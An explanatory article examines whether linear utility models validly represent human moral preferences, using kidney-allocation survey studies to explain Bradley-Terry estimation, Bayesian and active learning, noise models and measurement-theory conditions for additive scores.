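# Is Linear Utility a Valid Assumption When Eliciting Human Moral Preferences?

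## What is moral preference elicitation, and what does it assume?

Moral preference elicitation is a family of survey methods for learning which choices people think are right when a decision helps some people and harms others. Researchers show a person pairs of hypothetical cases, ask which case should get priority, and fit a mathematical model to the answers to predict the person's judgement of new cases. Many of these models score each case as a weighted sum of its features. Much of the evidence on whether moral judgements fit that form comes from one setting, the allocation of donated kidneys.

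In a typical question, participants decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from a transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, presented this pair to members of an online panel, and the answers split 53 to 47 in favour of A. When Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, showed nearly the same two patients to twenty people and asked for their reasons, twelve chose A. One interviewee was torn but chose B for the extra years of life. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and decided by time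 spent waiting.

### From answers to a score

A feature is a recorded attribute of a case, such as years on the waiting list. A utility function turns the features of a case into a single number, and the case with the higher number goes first. A linear utility function, the simplest version, multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results.

$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

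Suppose the weights are 1 point for each year of life gained, 8 for each dependent, 2 for each year waited, and 0 for working hours and obesity. Patient A scores 10 + 8 + 10 = 28 and patient B scores 20 + 0 + 6 = 26, so A gets the kidney. If the weight on dependents were 5 instead, A would score 25 and B would get the kidney. The weights act as exchange rates, so at 8 points, one dependent offsets eight years of life gained. This rate is the same whether the dependent is the patient's first or third, and whether the patient has waited one year or seven.

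The researcher has to infer the weights from people's answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which repeatedly shows a person a pair of options, records the answer, and finds the model that best reproduces all the answers so far. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model often predicts the probability of each choice. This is commonly done with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing option A over option B rises as A's score increases relative to B's. In the largest of the kidney studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), each participant answered 60 comparisons per session, with eight features per patient. A model fitted to such answers can rank any two patients whose features are on record, including pairs the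 participant never saw.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, advise against asking people directly for their weights, although it would be simpler, because people are better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much each should count in a conflict. The twenty interviews support this advice. After making their choices, participants saw five descriptions of ways to decide, and many picked "assign weights and add them up" as the closest to their own. When pressed for the weights, they could give only relative ones. The fact that many chose this description is fairly weak support for linear utility, since a person can weigh considerations against each other without trading them off at a constant rate.

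### Why people want such a model

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. A model trained on the surgeon's judgements in hundreds of earlier conflicts could serve as a check, though the surgeon would still make the decision. The surgeon would have reason to be more confident if the model's prediction matched their choice, and to stop and think if it didn't.

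The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for matching donated organs to patients in the United States, already ranks lung candidates by a sum of points. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the version in force since May 2026. Expected survival without a transplant, expected survival after one, and access for children and past donors each carry 23.61% of the available points. Biological difficulty of matching carries 14.17%, and distance between hospitals carries 15%. According to Valapour, some of the original weights came from exercises that inferred priorities from people's choices.

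Kidneys were to follow, with a proposed score that multiplies each of ten characteristics by a weight, according to Healio's *Continuous kidney allocation may be the future alternative* (2021). Larkin's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (2022) reports that 431 people compared pairs of attributes to help set the weights. Transplant hospital staff made up 65% of them, patients 10% and the general public about 1%, so the unadjusted results mostly reflect the priorities of professionals. The work stalled in 2025, when HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, told it to pause policy development of this kind while it dealt with organs going to patients out of sequence, according to the agency's *A Year in Review* (2026).

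Designers of other systems collect the same sort of answer. For vehicles, *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a training method in which people watch two driving sequences and pick the more ethically appropriate one. Developers of language models commonly ask people which of two responses to a prompt they prefer. They use the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a single score. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) calls this the standard approach.

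The technique is older than these uses. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in 1976, represents a preference as a set of trade-offs among several objectives. Researchers in marketing, transport, economics and health care developed surveys to infer such trade-offs from people's choices between described options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) places today's moral comparisons in that survey tradition. The moral applications became popular in 2018 with the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about driverless cars, and spread to food donation in 2019 and kidney exchange in 2020.

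### What linear utility does not mean

Additive utility sums a separate contribution from each feature, and each contribution may follow a straight line, a curve or a step. Linear utility is the special case in which they all follow straight lines. The American lung score is a sum of parts with fixed shares, and it uses both a straight line and a curve. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line with the expected days of life over five years. Points for urgency follow a steep curve, so losing a month of expected survival adds many more points when few months remain. A patient with half a year of expected survival in the coming year gets about 4 of the 23.61 urgency points, compared with nearly 12 on a straight line, and a patient with no expected survival gets all of them.

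Linear utility also does not imply utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In this literature, a utility function simply ranks options. Keswani and colleagues point out in their paper on active learning that it can represent people who decide on other grounds, such as a patient's past misbehaviour. For example, someone who thinks violent offenders deserve to be near the back of the queue may have a linear utility function with a large negative weight on past crimes.

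Economists often use "linear utility" to describe a person who is neutral towards risk, and so values a certain 20 years of life the same as an even chance of 10 or 30. The kidney comparisons present the years gained as certain, so the answers do not show how a participant would value that gamble. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat probability as a separate complication, since no doctor knows that a patient will live exactly 42 more years. The largest kidney study did include the chance of organ rejection among its eight features, but it just assigned that chance a weight, as it did for features such as obesity and time waited.

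Here, a moral preference is a person's judgement of which of two options is the right one to choose when others stand to gain or lose. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, not whom the participant would like to give it to. A moral value is more general, such as the belief that urgent need comes first. A preference does not always reveal the value behind it. Among the twenty interviewees, some cared about time on the waiting list because it signalled urgency, some because it measured years of suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair to respect a queue. They could all give waiting time the same weight and still disagree about a patient who had waited for years in fairly good health. OpenAI's CoVal dataset addresses the same problem for language models. Participants wrote down what they wanted from a response to a particular prompt, which helps researchers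 trace a disagreement over responses to the values behind it.

### The assumptions

A researcher who lets a linear score stand in for a person's moral judgement relies on six assumptions.

1. Considerations add at fixed rates. An extra year of waiting counts the same however long the wait already is and whatever else is true of the patient. One commenter in the kidney exercise that Larkin reports wanted to drop this rule for hard-to-match patients with blood type B, who would earn 1 unit of credit for the first year, 1.3 for the second and 1.6 for the third. Interactions, where the importance of one feature depends on another, break the assumption too. Two of the interviewees held that child dependents matter only when the children, or the patient, are young.

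2. One ranking lies behind the answers. A person who puts A above B and B above C must then put A above C, a property called transitivity. Any score imposes it, linear or not.

3. Answers are stable. Most surveys question each person once. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who wants resources spread equally across hospitals on one day and concentrated to treat the most patients on the next, with nothing relevant having changed. A survey on either day alone would have recorded a clear view.

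4. The person can choose. Flanigan and Si give the case of a runaway trolley that will hit either a thousand people or the respondent's mother, where two strong considerations may conflict with no resolution. If the trolley threatens an old sandwich or a plastic bag, the respondent may have no answer because nothing much is at stake. A survey that forces a choice gets one in both cases.

5. A person can judge each case alone. Flanigan and Si call this separability. It fails for someone who wants a system not to harm one group disproportionately, because the right answer for one pair then depends on what the system does in all the others.

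6. The record includes every feature that matters. The first study by Boerstler and colleagues described patients by four features and the second by five. Four of the twenty interviewees, who saw six, said that they needed more information and that it might change their judgement.

The assumption of fixed rates is the only one specific to linear utility. Researchers can relax it by fitting curves or interactions, and the neural networks that score language-model responses don't require it. But these networks still produce a single ranking, and their designers still assume that people's answers are stable and decisive, so a more flexible formula doesn't solve the other problems. A failure of one assumption can also look like a failure of another. If a patient's description leaves out a detail, a respondent who guesses it differently on different days will look unstable. Flanigan and Si show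 that a person with firm views about the overall pattern of decisions can appear inconsistent when a survey asks about one pair at a time.

### Three senses of validity

Whether linear utility is a valid assumption depends on what the model is for. It may be enough for the model to predict a person's choices in new cases. A more demanding standard is that it describes how the person makes those choices. A third standard is that it fairly represents what the person wants a system to do.

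Two models can predict a person's choices about equally well but describe different ways of making them. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted several models to the choices of one participant in the Boerstler data. Logistic regression, the standard linear method, predicted 76% of the choices held back for testing. A model that allowed thresholds and interactions predicted 78%, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In the flexible model, the participant treated dependents almost as a yes-or-no matter and gave weight to years of life only when a patient had no dependents. The linear model showed neither pattern. Cousins and colleagues inferred this process from choices alone, so it remains a hypothesis about the participant's thinking, but it is plausible. An interviewee in the earlier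 study said that one dependent or two made no difference, because the suffering was enormous either way.

We could describe people's decision process correctly and still not know what they want from a system. Some interviewees thought they were biased about certain features, for instance because being a parent made them favour patients with dependents, and hoped a computer would be more objective. A model that predicted all their choices and reproduced all their reasoning would include the bias they wanted to leave out.

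Cousins and colleagues suggest that prediction may be enough for an online recommender system, where the reasons matter little. Kidney allocation has no agreed right answers to test a model against, so people need to be able to inspect the model's reasoning and decide whether they endorse it. Asking people directly how they decide helps only partly, because many interview participants conflated the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as policy.

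## How are moral weights estimated from pairwise choices?

The Bradley-Terry model turns the two patients' scores into a probability of each choice. This lets a single set of weights fit someone who favours patient A on Monday and patient B on Tuesday, which would be impossible if the patient with the higher score always got the kidney. Researchers then look for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

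### The Bradley-Terry model

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each player has a positive strength, π, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths.

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

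To apply this to patients, let a patient's strength be $e^{u}$, where u is the patient's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

The probability of choosing A is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. If each score is a weighted sum of features, the gap is a weighted sum of the differences between the patients' features.

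$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = w_1(x_{A1} - x_{B1}) + \dots + w_d(x_{Ad} - x_{Bd})$$

According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), Springall proposed building the scores from features in 1973. Moral applications depend on this step because it allows new patients to be scored. A weight on dependents applies to any patient who has dependents, whereas a table of chess ratings covers only the players already in it.

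Suppose patient A would gain 10 years of life and has two dependents, while patient B would gain 20 years and has none. If a person gives each year a weight of 0.1 and each dependent a weight of 0.8, A scores 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6 and B scores 2.0. The gap is 0.6, so this person chooses A with probability 0.646. We should expect them to choose B in about 35 of 100 such choices, despite B's lower score.

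### Finding the weights

We can estimate the weights by running the calculation backwards from a respondent's choices. Suppose a respondent has answered two questions 100 times each. In the first, the patients are alike except that A would gain 10 more years, and the respondent chose A 73 times. The log-odds are log(73/27), or about 1.0, so each year has a weight of 0.1. The second question is the pair above, where the respondent chose A 65 times, for log-odds of about 0.6. That is the contribution of two dependents minus the contribution of ten years. Ten years contribute 1.0, so two dependents contribute 1.6, which gives each dependent a weight of 0.8.

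Real surveys rarely repeat a question that often. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, 46 of the 60 questions in each session had randomly drawn features. Each pair puts a different mixture of features at stake, so the researcher has to find the weights jointly. For any candidate weights, we can work out the probability of every answer the person gave and multiply these probabilities together. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weights that make the product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the quantity to maximise is

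$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_j \log \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_j^{\text{chosen}} - x_j^{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and the dot means "multiply each difference by its weight and add the results". This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with feature differences as its inputs. *Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on luck in games, states the equivalence for players' ratings. The likelihood has no minor peaks where a search could get stuck, so a computer can start from any weights and adjust them to increase it.

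An ordinary logistic regression also includes a constant term, but a constant added to every patient's score cancels when we take the difference between two scores, as Cattelan points out. A constant added to the difference itself would represent a habit of picking the patient on the left. The respondent's characteristics cancel too. A doctor's age adds the same amount to both patients' scores, so researchers can use it only in combination with a patient's feature, for example by letting the weight on dependents vary with the doctor's age.

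If someone always chooses the patient with more years to gain, the best estimate of their weight on years is infinite, because every increase in the weight makes their answers slightly more probable. Cattelan describes the same problem for a player who wins every match. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. It keeps the estimates finite, but their size then depends partly on the penalty the researcher chose.

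The method scales to very large surveys. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. They proposed a separate set of weights for each voter, with a Gaussian rule instead of the logistic one. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) instead fits one Bradley-Terry model per country, each with 24 weights. It covers the 137 countries that had at least 1,000 complete scenarios and a model that matched at least half of the answers used to fit it. This accuracy requirement is weak because random guessing would also match about half of the answers.

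*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the dominant approach for language models too. Developers train reward models by maximising the same sum of log probabilities.

### What the numbers mean

With these weights, one dependent again offsets eight years of life. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes neither this rate nor the ranking of patients. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer et al., 2026) therefore scales each person's weight vector to a standard length before combining the vectors.

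A weight is hard to interpret without its unit. Boerstler and colleagues measured life gained in decades in one study and in years in the other. A weight of 0.1 per year is the same as 1.0 per decade, so switching from years to decades moves the weight from below 0.8 per dependent to above it, even though the person's priorities haven't changed. A feature's influence also depends on its range. In the study that used years, patients could gain up to 25 years of life and have up to three dependents. With our weights, life gained can change a score by up to 2.5 points and dependents by up to 2.4, so the two features have almost equal influence in that survey despite the eightfold difference in weights.

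The larger the weights are overall, the more consistently a person answers. If we double both weights, the gap between A and B grows from 0.6 to 1.2 and the probability of choosing A rises from 65% to 77%. With weights ten times as large it is 99.8%, and with weights a tenth as large it is 51.5%. The ratio of the weights stays the same, so a dependent is worth eight years in all four cases. Larger weights do not show that someone cares more about patients, because strong feelings with a lot of noise can produce the same choices as weak feelings with little noise. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rely on this when they fix the noise at 1 and let the size of the scores account for any difference.

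Reading the odds as a ratio of moral value is also a mistake. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. They are criticizing a kidney exchange system by Freedman and colleagues, who learned strengths for eight types of patient from 289 online workers. The system used these strengths as measures of benefit to choose between plans that would match equally many patients. In our example, the strengths of A and B are 13.5 and 7.4, a ratio of 1.8. If the same person answered more consistently, so that their weights doubled, the ratio would be 3.3, even though they would still rank everyone the same way.

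When one model is fitted to many people's choices, disagreement between them is hard to tell apart from randomness in each person's answers. The 53 to 47 split in the Boerstler study gives log-odds of about 0.12. That figure could come from people who each answer almost at random, or from a population where 53% always choose A and 47% always choose B. Similarly, a country's weights in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* could be small because its residents are undecided or because they firmly disagree with each other.

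### Thurstone and Luce

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an account of the noise in 1927. Each option has a true strength, but people perceive it with some error and choose whichever option seems stronger at the time. In the simplest version, the errors are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation s. The probability of choosing A is then

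$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(A) - u(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that often describes the largest of many random quantities, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues explain one way to interpret the difference. Suppose many small stimuli contribute to a person's impression of an option. If the impression is their average, the errors are roughly Gaussian, and if it is the strongest of them, a common result is the Gumbel distribution. Economists know both versions as random utility models, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains.

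Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted Bradley-Terry and Gaussian models are usually very similar. For example, if √2 s is 1 and the weights are 0.0625 per year and 0.5 per dependent, the gap between our two patients is 0.375, and the Gaussian formula also gives 0.646. These weights are smaller, but one dependent still offsets eight years. The models differ more when one option is strongly favored. For a pair with ten times this gap, the Bradley-Terry model gives the unexpected answer about once in 400 choices, and the Gaussian model about once in 11,000, so one careless click on an easy question changes the Gaussian weights much more. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) also finds that the assumed noise can significantly affect parameter inference.

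In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry model from a condition on choices, without a theory of perception. This condition, called the choice axiom, relates choices from a set of options T to choices from a subset S.

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}$$

When an option drops out, the odds between any two of the others stay the same. This axiom holds exactly when every option has a fixed strength and people choose each option with probability proportional to its strength. For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Cousins and colleagues derive the logistic and Gaussian versions from different axioms.

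Luce's condition is demanding. Suppose we add a patient C with the same features as B. The strengths are now 13.5, 7.4 and 7.4, so the probability of choosing A falls from 0.646 to 0.477. But if someone favours A because dependents matter to them, adding a second patient without dependents gives them no reason to choose A less often. A survey that only shows pairs of patients cannot directly test how people would choose among three.

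### Learning as a change in belief

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the single set of weights that best fits the answers, even when there are only a few, while Bayesian learning tracks how plausible each of many possible sets is.

Suppose we are sure that a year is worth 0.1 but unsure about dependents. One hypothesis puts 0.8 on each dependent, and a rival puts 0.2. Under the rival, A scores 1.4 and B still scores 2.0, so the probability of choosing A is 0.354. We start with even odds, and the respondent chooses A. Bayes' rule multiplies our belief in each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Belief in the 0.8 hypothesis becomes

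$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.646}{0.5 \times 0.646 + 0.5 \times 0.354} = 0.646$$

A second choice of A raises the probability of the hypothesis that favors A from 0.646 to about 0.77, while a choice of B returns it to 0.5. Predictions average over both hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. After the first answer, the chance that the respondent chooses A again is therefore 0.646 × 0.646 + 0.354 × 0.354, or 54%. This is more cautious than the 65% we would predict from the likelier hypothesis alone.

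The second update assumes that the two answers are independent once we know the weights. A respondent who recognises the pair and repeats the earlier answer provides almost no new evidence, but the calculation counts the second answer in full. Cattelan considers it more realistic to treat one person's answers as dependent. Existing models that do this have more parameters and are harder to fit.

The same rule applies to all possible weights at once. It starts with a prior, which is the plausibility of each set of weights before any answers, and multiplies it by the probability of each answer given those weights. The result is the posterior.

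$$p(w \mid \text{answers}) \propto p(w) \prod_j \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_j^{\text{chosen}} - x_j^{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

In our pair, A has the higher score whenever two dependents outweigh ten years, so choosing A makes it more likely that a dependent is worth more than five years to that person. Lower values remain possible, because people who hold them sometimes choose A too. This posterior has no simple formula, so researchers approximate it with a bell curve or draw samples from it. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights finds the most plausible set of weights. The penalty amounts to a prior belief that the weights are small.

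A Gaussian process is a prior over scoring functions that does not assume the score is a weighted sum. Before any answers are collected, the scores of any group of patients follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called a kernel sets how closely the scores of two patients move together. An answer about a patient with two dependents then shifts the estimates for similar patients with one or three, without requiring scores to change linearly with the number of dependents.

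Houlsby and colleagues apply this to pairwise choices, using a model by Chu and Ghahramani with Thurstone's Gaussian noise. They show that the gap between two scores is also a Gaussian process. For two questions, A against B and C against D, its kernel is

$$k(A,C) + k(B,D) - k(A,D) - k(B,C)$$

With the simplest kernel, $k(x,x') = x \cdot x'$, this reduces to $(A-B)\cdot(C-D)$, and the model is again a weighted sum with uncertain weights. An answer to one question then informs another to the extent that both trade off the same features. More flexible kernels allow a third dependent to count for less than the first, but they generally need more data. In simulations of active learning, Keswani and colleagues found that a common flexible kernel did no better than the linear one and sometimes did worse. This is unsurprising because most of their simulated people had linear utilities.

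### Choosing the next question

Answering questions takes time, and some answers add very little information. Active learning picks pairs based on earlier answers, rather than at random as in an ordinary survey, to try to learn more from each answer.

One approach uses the version space, the set of weights consistent with every answer so far. Each answer rules out part of the space, so the ideal question cuts what remains in half. Suppose someone values a dependent as much as 8 years of life, but we know only that the figure is between 0 and 12.

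1. We ask whether a patient with two dependents should come before one who would gain 12 more years. The respondent says yes, so the rate is above 6.
2. We raise the difference to 18 years. The respondent says no, so the rate is below 9.
3. We try 15 years. The respondent says yes, so the rate is between 7.5 and 9.

Three answers have cut the range from 12 years to 1.5. With many features, the exact middle of the space is hard to find, so Keswani and colleagues use a shortcut by Tong and Koller. They fit a support vector machine, which computes the weights that separate the recorded answers by the widest margin. They then draw 1,000 random pairs and ask about the pair whose predicted scores are closest.

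The weakness of this approach is that it assumes every answer is correct. If the respondent answers the first question by mistake, the true rate of 8 falls outside the range, and later questions test the wrong rates. A support vector machine can tolerate some contradictory answers, but the method still favours near-ties, where mistakes are most likely.

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2011, allows for noise. It measures uncertainty by entropy. For a choice between two options, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. BALD picks the question x with the largest value of

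$$H[y \mid x, \text{answers}] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[y \mid x, w]\big]$$

where y is the respondent's answer to x. The left-hand term is our uncertainty about that answer given everything we know so far. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew the person's weights. The difference is the part that comes from not knowing the weights, and so it measures how much the answer should teach us about them.

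We can compute this for the two hypotheses about dependents, starting from even odds. The table lists each patient's years gained and number of dependents.

| Patient A | Patient B | P(A) if a dependent is worth 0.8 | P(A) if worth 0.2 | Uncertainty now (bits) | Uncertainty if we knew the weights | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 2 dependents | 20 years, none | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
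| 10 years, 3 dependents | 25 years, none | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 10 years, 1 dependent | 10 years, 1 dependent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 25 years, 2 dependents | 5 years, none | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

BALD would select the pair that sets three dependents against 15 extra years, where the hypotheses disagree most. Uncertainty sampling, a simpler method, is based only on how uncertain the answer is now, as *Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) explains. It would rank the top three pairs equally, even though the patients in the third are identical and the answer would provide no information. Houlsby and colleagues note that methods of this kind can repeatedly select questions where the answers are mostly noise. Learning can also be slow, since even the best question in the table yields 0.13 bits and it takes 1 bit to settle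 between the two hypotheses.

BALD takes fairly little computation. A more direct method would update the posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, but Houlsby and colleagues rearrange the calculation so that it needs only the current posterior and the entropy of a single answer. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses the same formula to learn a decision-maker's weights on several objectives from pairwise comparisons. BALD chooses each question without considering later ones, because finding the best set of questions in advance is intractable in general.

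When Keswani and colleagues simulated people with stable, noiseless linear utilities, the version-space method and BALD both predicted choices better than random questioning did. This advantage can shrink or vanish in simulations that break those conditions. Another drawback of both methods is that their questions depend on the assumed model. If the model assumes linear utility, they won't choose questions to test whether a third dependent counts as much as the first. Random questions are less efficient, but the answers are more useful for testing a different model later.

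### Noise in the answer and noise in the weights

The models described so far keep the person's weights fixed and add noise afterwards. Keswani and colleagues call this response noise, as opposed to preference noise, where the weights vary from one question to the next.

- **Response noise:** the person chooses A if $w \cdot (x_A - x_B) + \varepsilon > 0$, where ε is a fresh random error each time.
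- **Preference noise:** the person draws new weights w from a bell curve around their average weights, and chooses A if $w \cdot (x_A - x_B) > 0$.

A person with response noise has a settled view of what a dependent is worth but sometimes misapplies it. With preference noise, the view itself changes, so a person might treat a dependent as worth ten years in one question and four in the next, and apply each rate perfectly. In our original pair, A is better at the ten-year rate and B at the four-year rate.

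A single pair cannot distinguish response noise from preference noise, since either could produce a 0.646 chance of choosing A. A second pair with the differences halved, to one dependent against five years, can distinguish them. With response noise, the utility gap shrinks to 0.3 and the probability falls to 0.574. With preference noise, the probability stays at 0.646, because whenever two dependents outweigh ten years, one dependent also outweighs five.

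Preference noise is more plausible in some cases. Suppose two patients are identical except that A would gain one more year of life. With our weights, the Bradley-Terry model gives A only a 52.5% chance of being chosen, but it is hard to believe that someone who values years of life would choose B almost half the time. A person whose weight on years varies but always stays positive would choose A every time. Preference noise also avoids the odd result with patient C, the duplicate of B. B and C always get the same score, so adding C leaves the chance of choosing A at 0.646.

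Thurstone's original model lets the errors for different options be correlated, but pairwise choices are not enough to fully determine those correlations. Cattelan shows that different patterns of correlation can imply exactly the same choice probabilities.

The kind of noise affects what the fitted weights represent. With response noise, more answers bring the estimate closer to a view the person holds, but with preference noise, the average may not be anyone's view. For example, a person who counts a dependent as worth 2 years half the time and 14 years the other half averages 8 years, but has never judged a case at that rate.

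## When can moral choices be represented by a weighted sum?

The methods described so far start with a formula and search for the weights that best fit people's choices. Measurement theorists instead start with a pattern of choices and work out what kind of score, if any, could reproduce it. Fairly weak conditions on the choices guarantee that some score exists, and stronger ones guarantee that it can be written as a weighted sum.

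### From a ranking to a score

If a person can compare any two patients on a finite list, and the answers are transitive, we can always give each patient a score that matches those answers. We put the patients in order and number them from the bottom, giving tied patients the same number. This method doesn't use the patients' features, so the scores may have no simple relation to those features.

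A sensible rule can fail to produce even a ranking. Cousins and colleagues mention tallying, a shortcut in which a person counts how many features favour each patient and picks the patient with more. If three patients are rated from 0 to 2 on three features, a person who tallies could pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents | Time waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
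| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A beats B on years and dependents, B beats C on years and time waited, and C beats A on dependents and time waited. If the winner of each pair is chosen, no score can fit the choices, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

When features vary continuously, there are infinitely many possible patients, so we can no longer score them by numbering them from the lowest-ranked up. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a score still exists if the ranking is continuous. Roughly, this means that a tiny change to a patient never reverses a clear preference.

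### From a score to score differences

We can't tell from a ranking how often a person will choose A over B. In the Bradley-Terry model, this probability depends on the gap between the two options' scores. Cousins and colleagues give three conditions under which choice probabilities must follow some rule based on such a gap.

- **Complementarity:** the probabilities of choosing A and of choosing B add up to 1, whichever patient the survey shows first.
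- **Weak transitivity:** a fixed, continuous rule gives the probability of choosing A over C from two others, A over B and B over C.
- **Codomain span:** for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, some other patient exists against whom the person would choose the original patient with that probability.

If all three conditions hold, every patient has a score, and the probability of choosing one patient over another is an S-shaped function σ of the difference between their scores. These differences add, so if A is chosen over B with probability σ(x) and B over C with probability σ(y), then A is chosen over C with probability σ(x + y).

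$$P(A \text{ over } C) = \sigma\big(\sigma^{-1}(P(A \text{ over } B)) + \sigma^{-1}(P(B \text{ over } C))\big)$$

Suppose someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. With the logistic curve, each figure corresponds to a gap of 1, and the gaps add up to 2, so the person should choose A over C 88% of the time. Thurstone's bell curve gives 89%. This is a strong restriction on behaviour. Ten patients form 45 pairs, and under weak transitivity the probabilities for nine well-chosen pairs determine the other 36, whereas without it each pair could have any probability.

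Cousins and colleagues stress that weak transitivity does not presuppose a single underlying utility function, which is true of that condition alone, but their theorem shows that the three conditions together produce one. Codomain span is a mathematical idealisation that can't hold exactly in a real survey. If a survey stops at 25 years of life and three dependents, nobody who values both would prefer another patient to the one with the maximum of each, so most of the required probabilities never arise.

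The S-shape is essential because a formula based on score differences only restricts choices if the probability has to rise with the difference. Cousins and colleagues prove that if we can list all the options, complementarity alone lets us write any set of choices as a function of score differences, even a circular one. In the tallying example, we could score A as 1, B as 2 and C as 4. The gaps are then 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 3 between A and C. Since the gaps all differ, we can reproduce the cycle with the rule "choose the lower score if the gap is 1 or 2, and the higher score if it is 3".

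### From score differences to a sum

To connect the score to the features, we also need independence between features, which means the trade-off between some features does not depend on the levels of the others. If a person thinks two dependents outweigh ten years of life when both patients have waited one year, they must still think so when both have waited seven years.

Debreu proved in 1960 that independence of this kind guarantees an additive score if at least three features matter and they vary continuously. With only two features, an additive score also requires double cancellation, a condition that the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey supplied in 1964. Suppose a person makes these two judgements.

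1. A patient with 10 years to gain and one dependent comes before a patient with 15 years and none.
2. A patient with 15 years and two dependents comes before a patient with 20 years and one.

Suppose a person puts a patient with 10 years and one dependent before a patient with 15 years and none, and a patient with 15 years and two dependents before a patient with 20 years and one. If the score is a sum, the first judgement implies that the first dependent adds more than the step from 10 to 15 years, and the second implies that the second dependent adds more than the step from 15 to 20. Two dependents therefore add more than the step from 10 to 20, so the person must also put a patient with 10 years and two dependents before a patient with 20 years and none. This holds even if years and dependents each contribute nonlinearly to the sum.

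These theorems assume that researchers can adjust one feature finely enough to offset any change in another. When features take only a few values, such as zero to three dependents and a few waiting times, independence and double cancellation can both hold even though no additive score fits the judgements, so researchers would also have to check longer chains of judgements.

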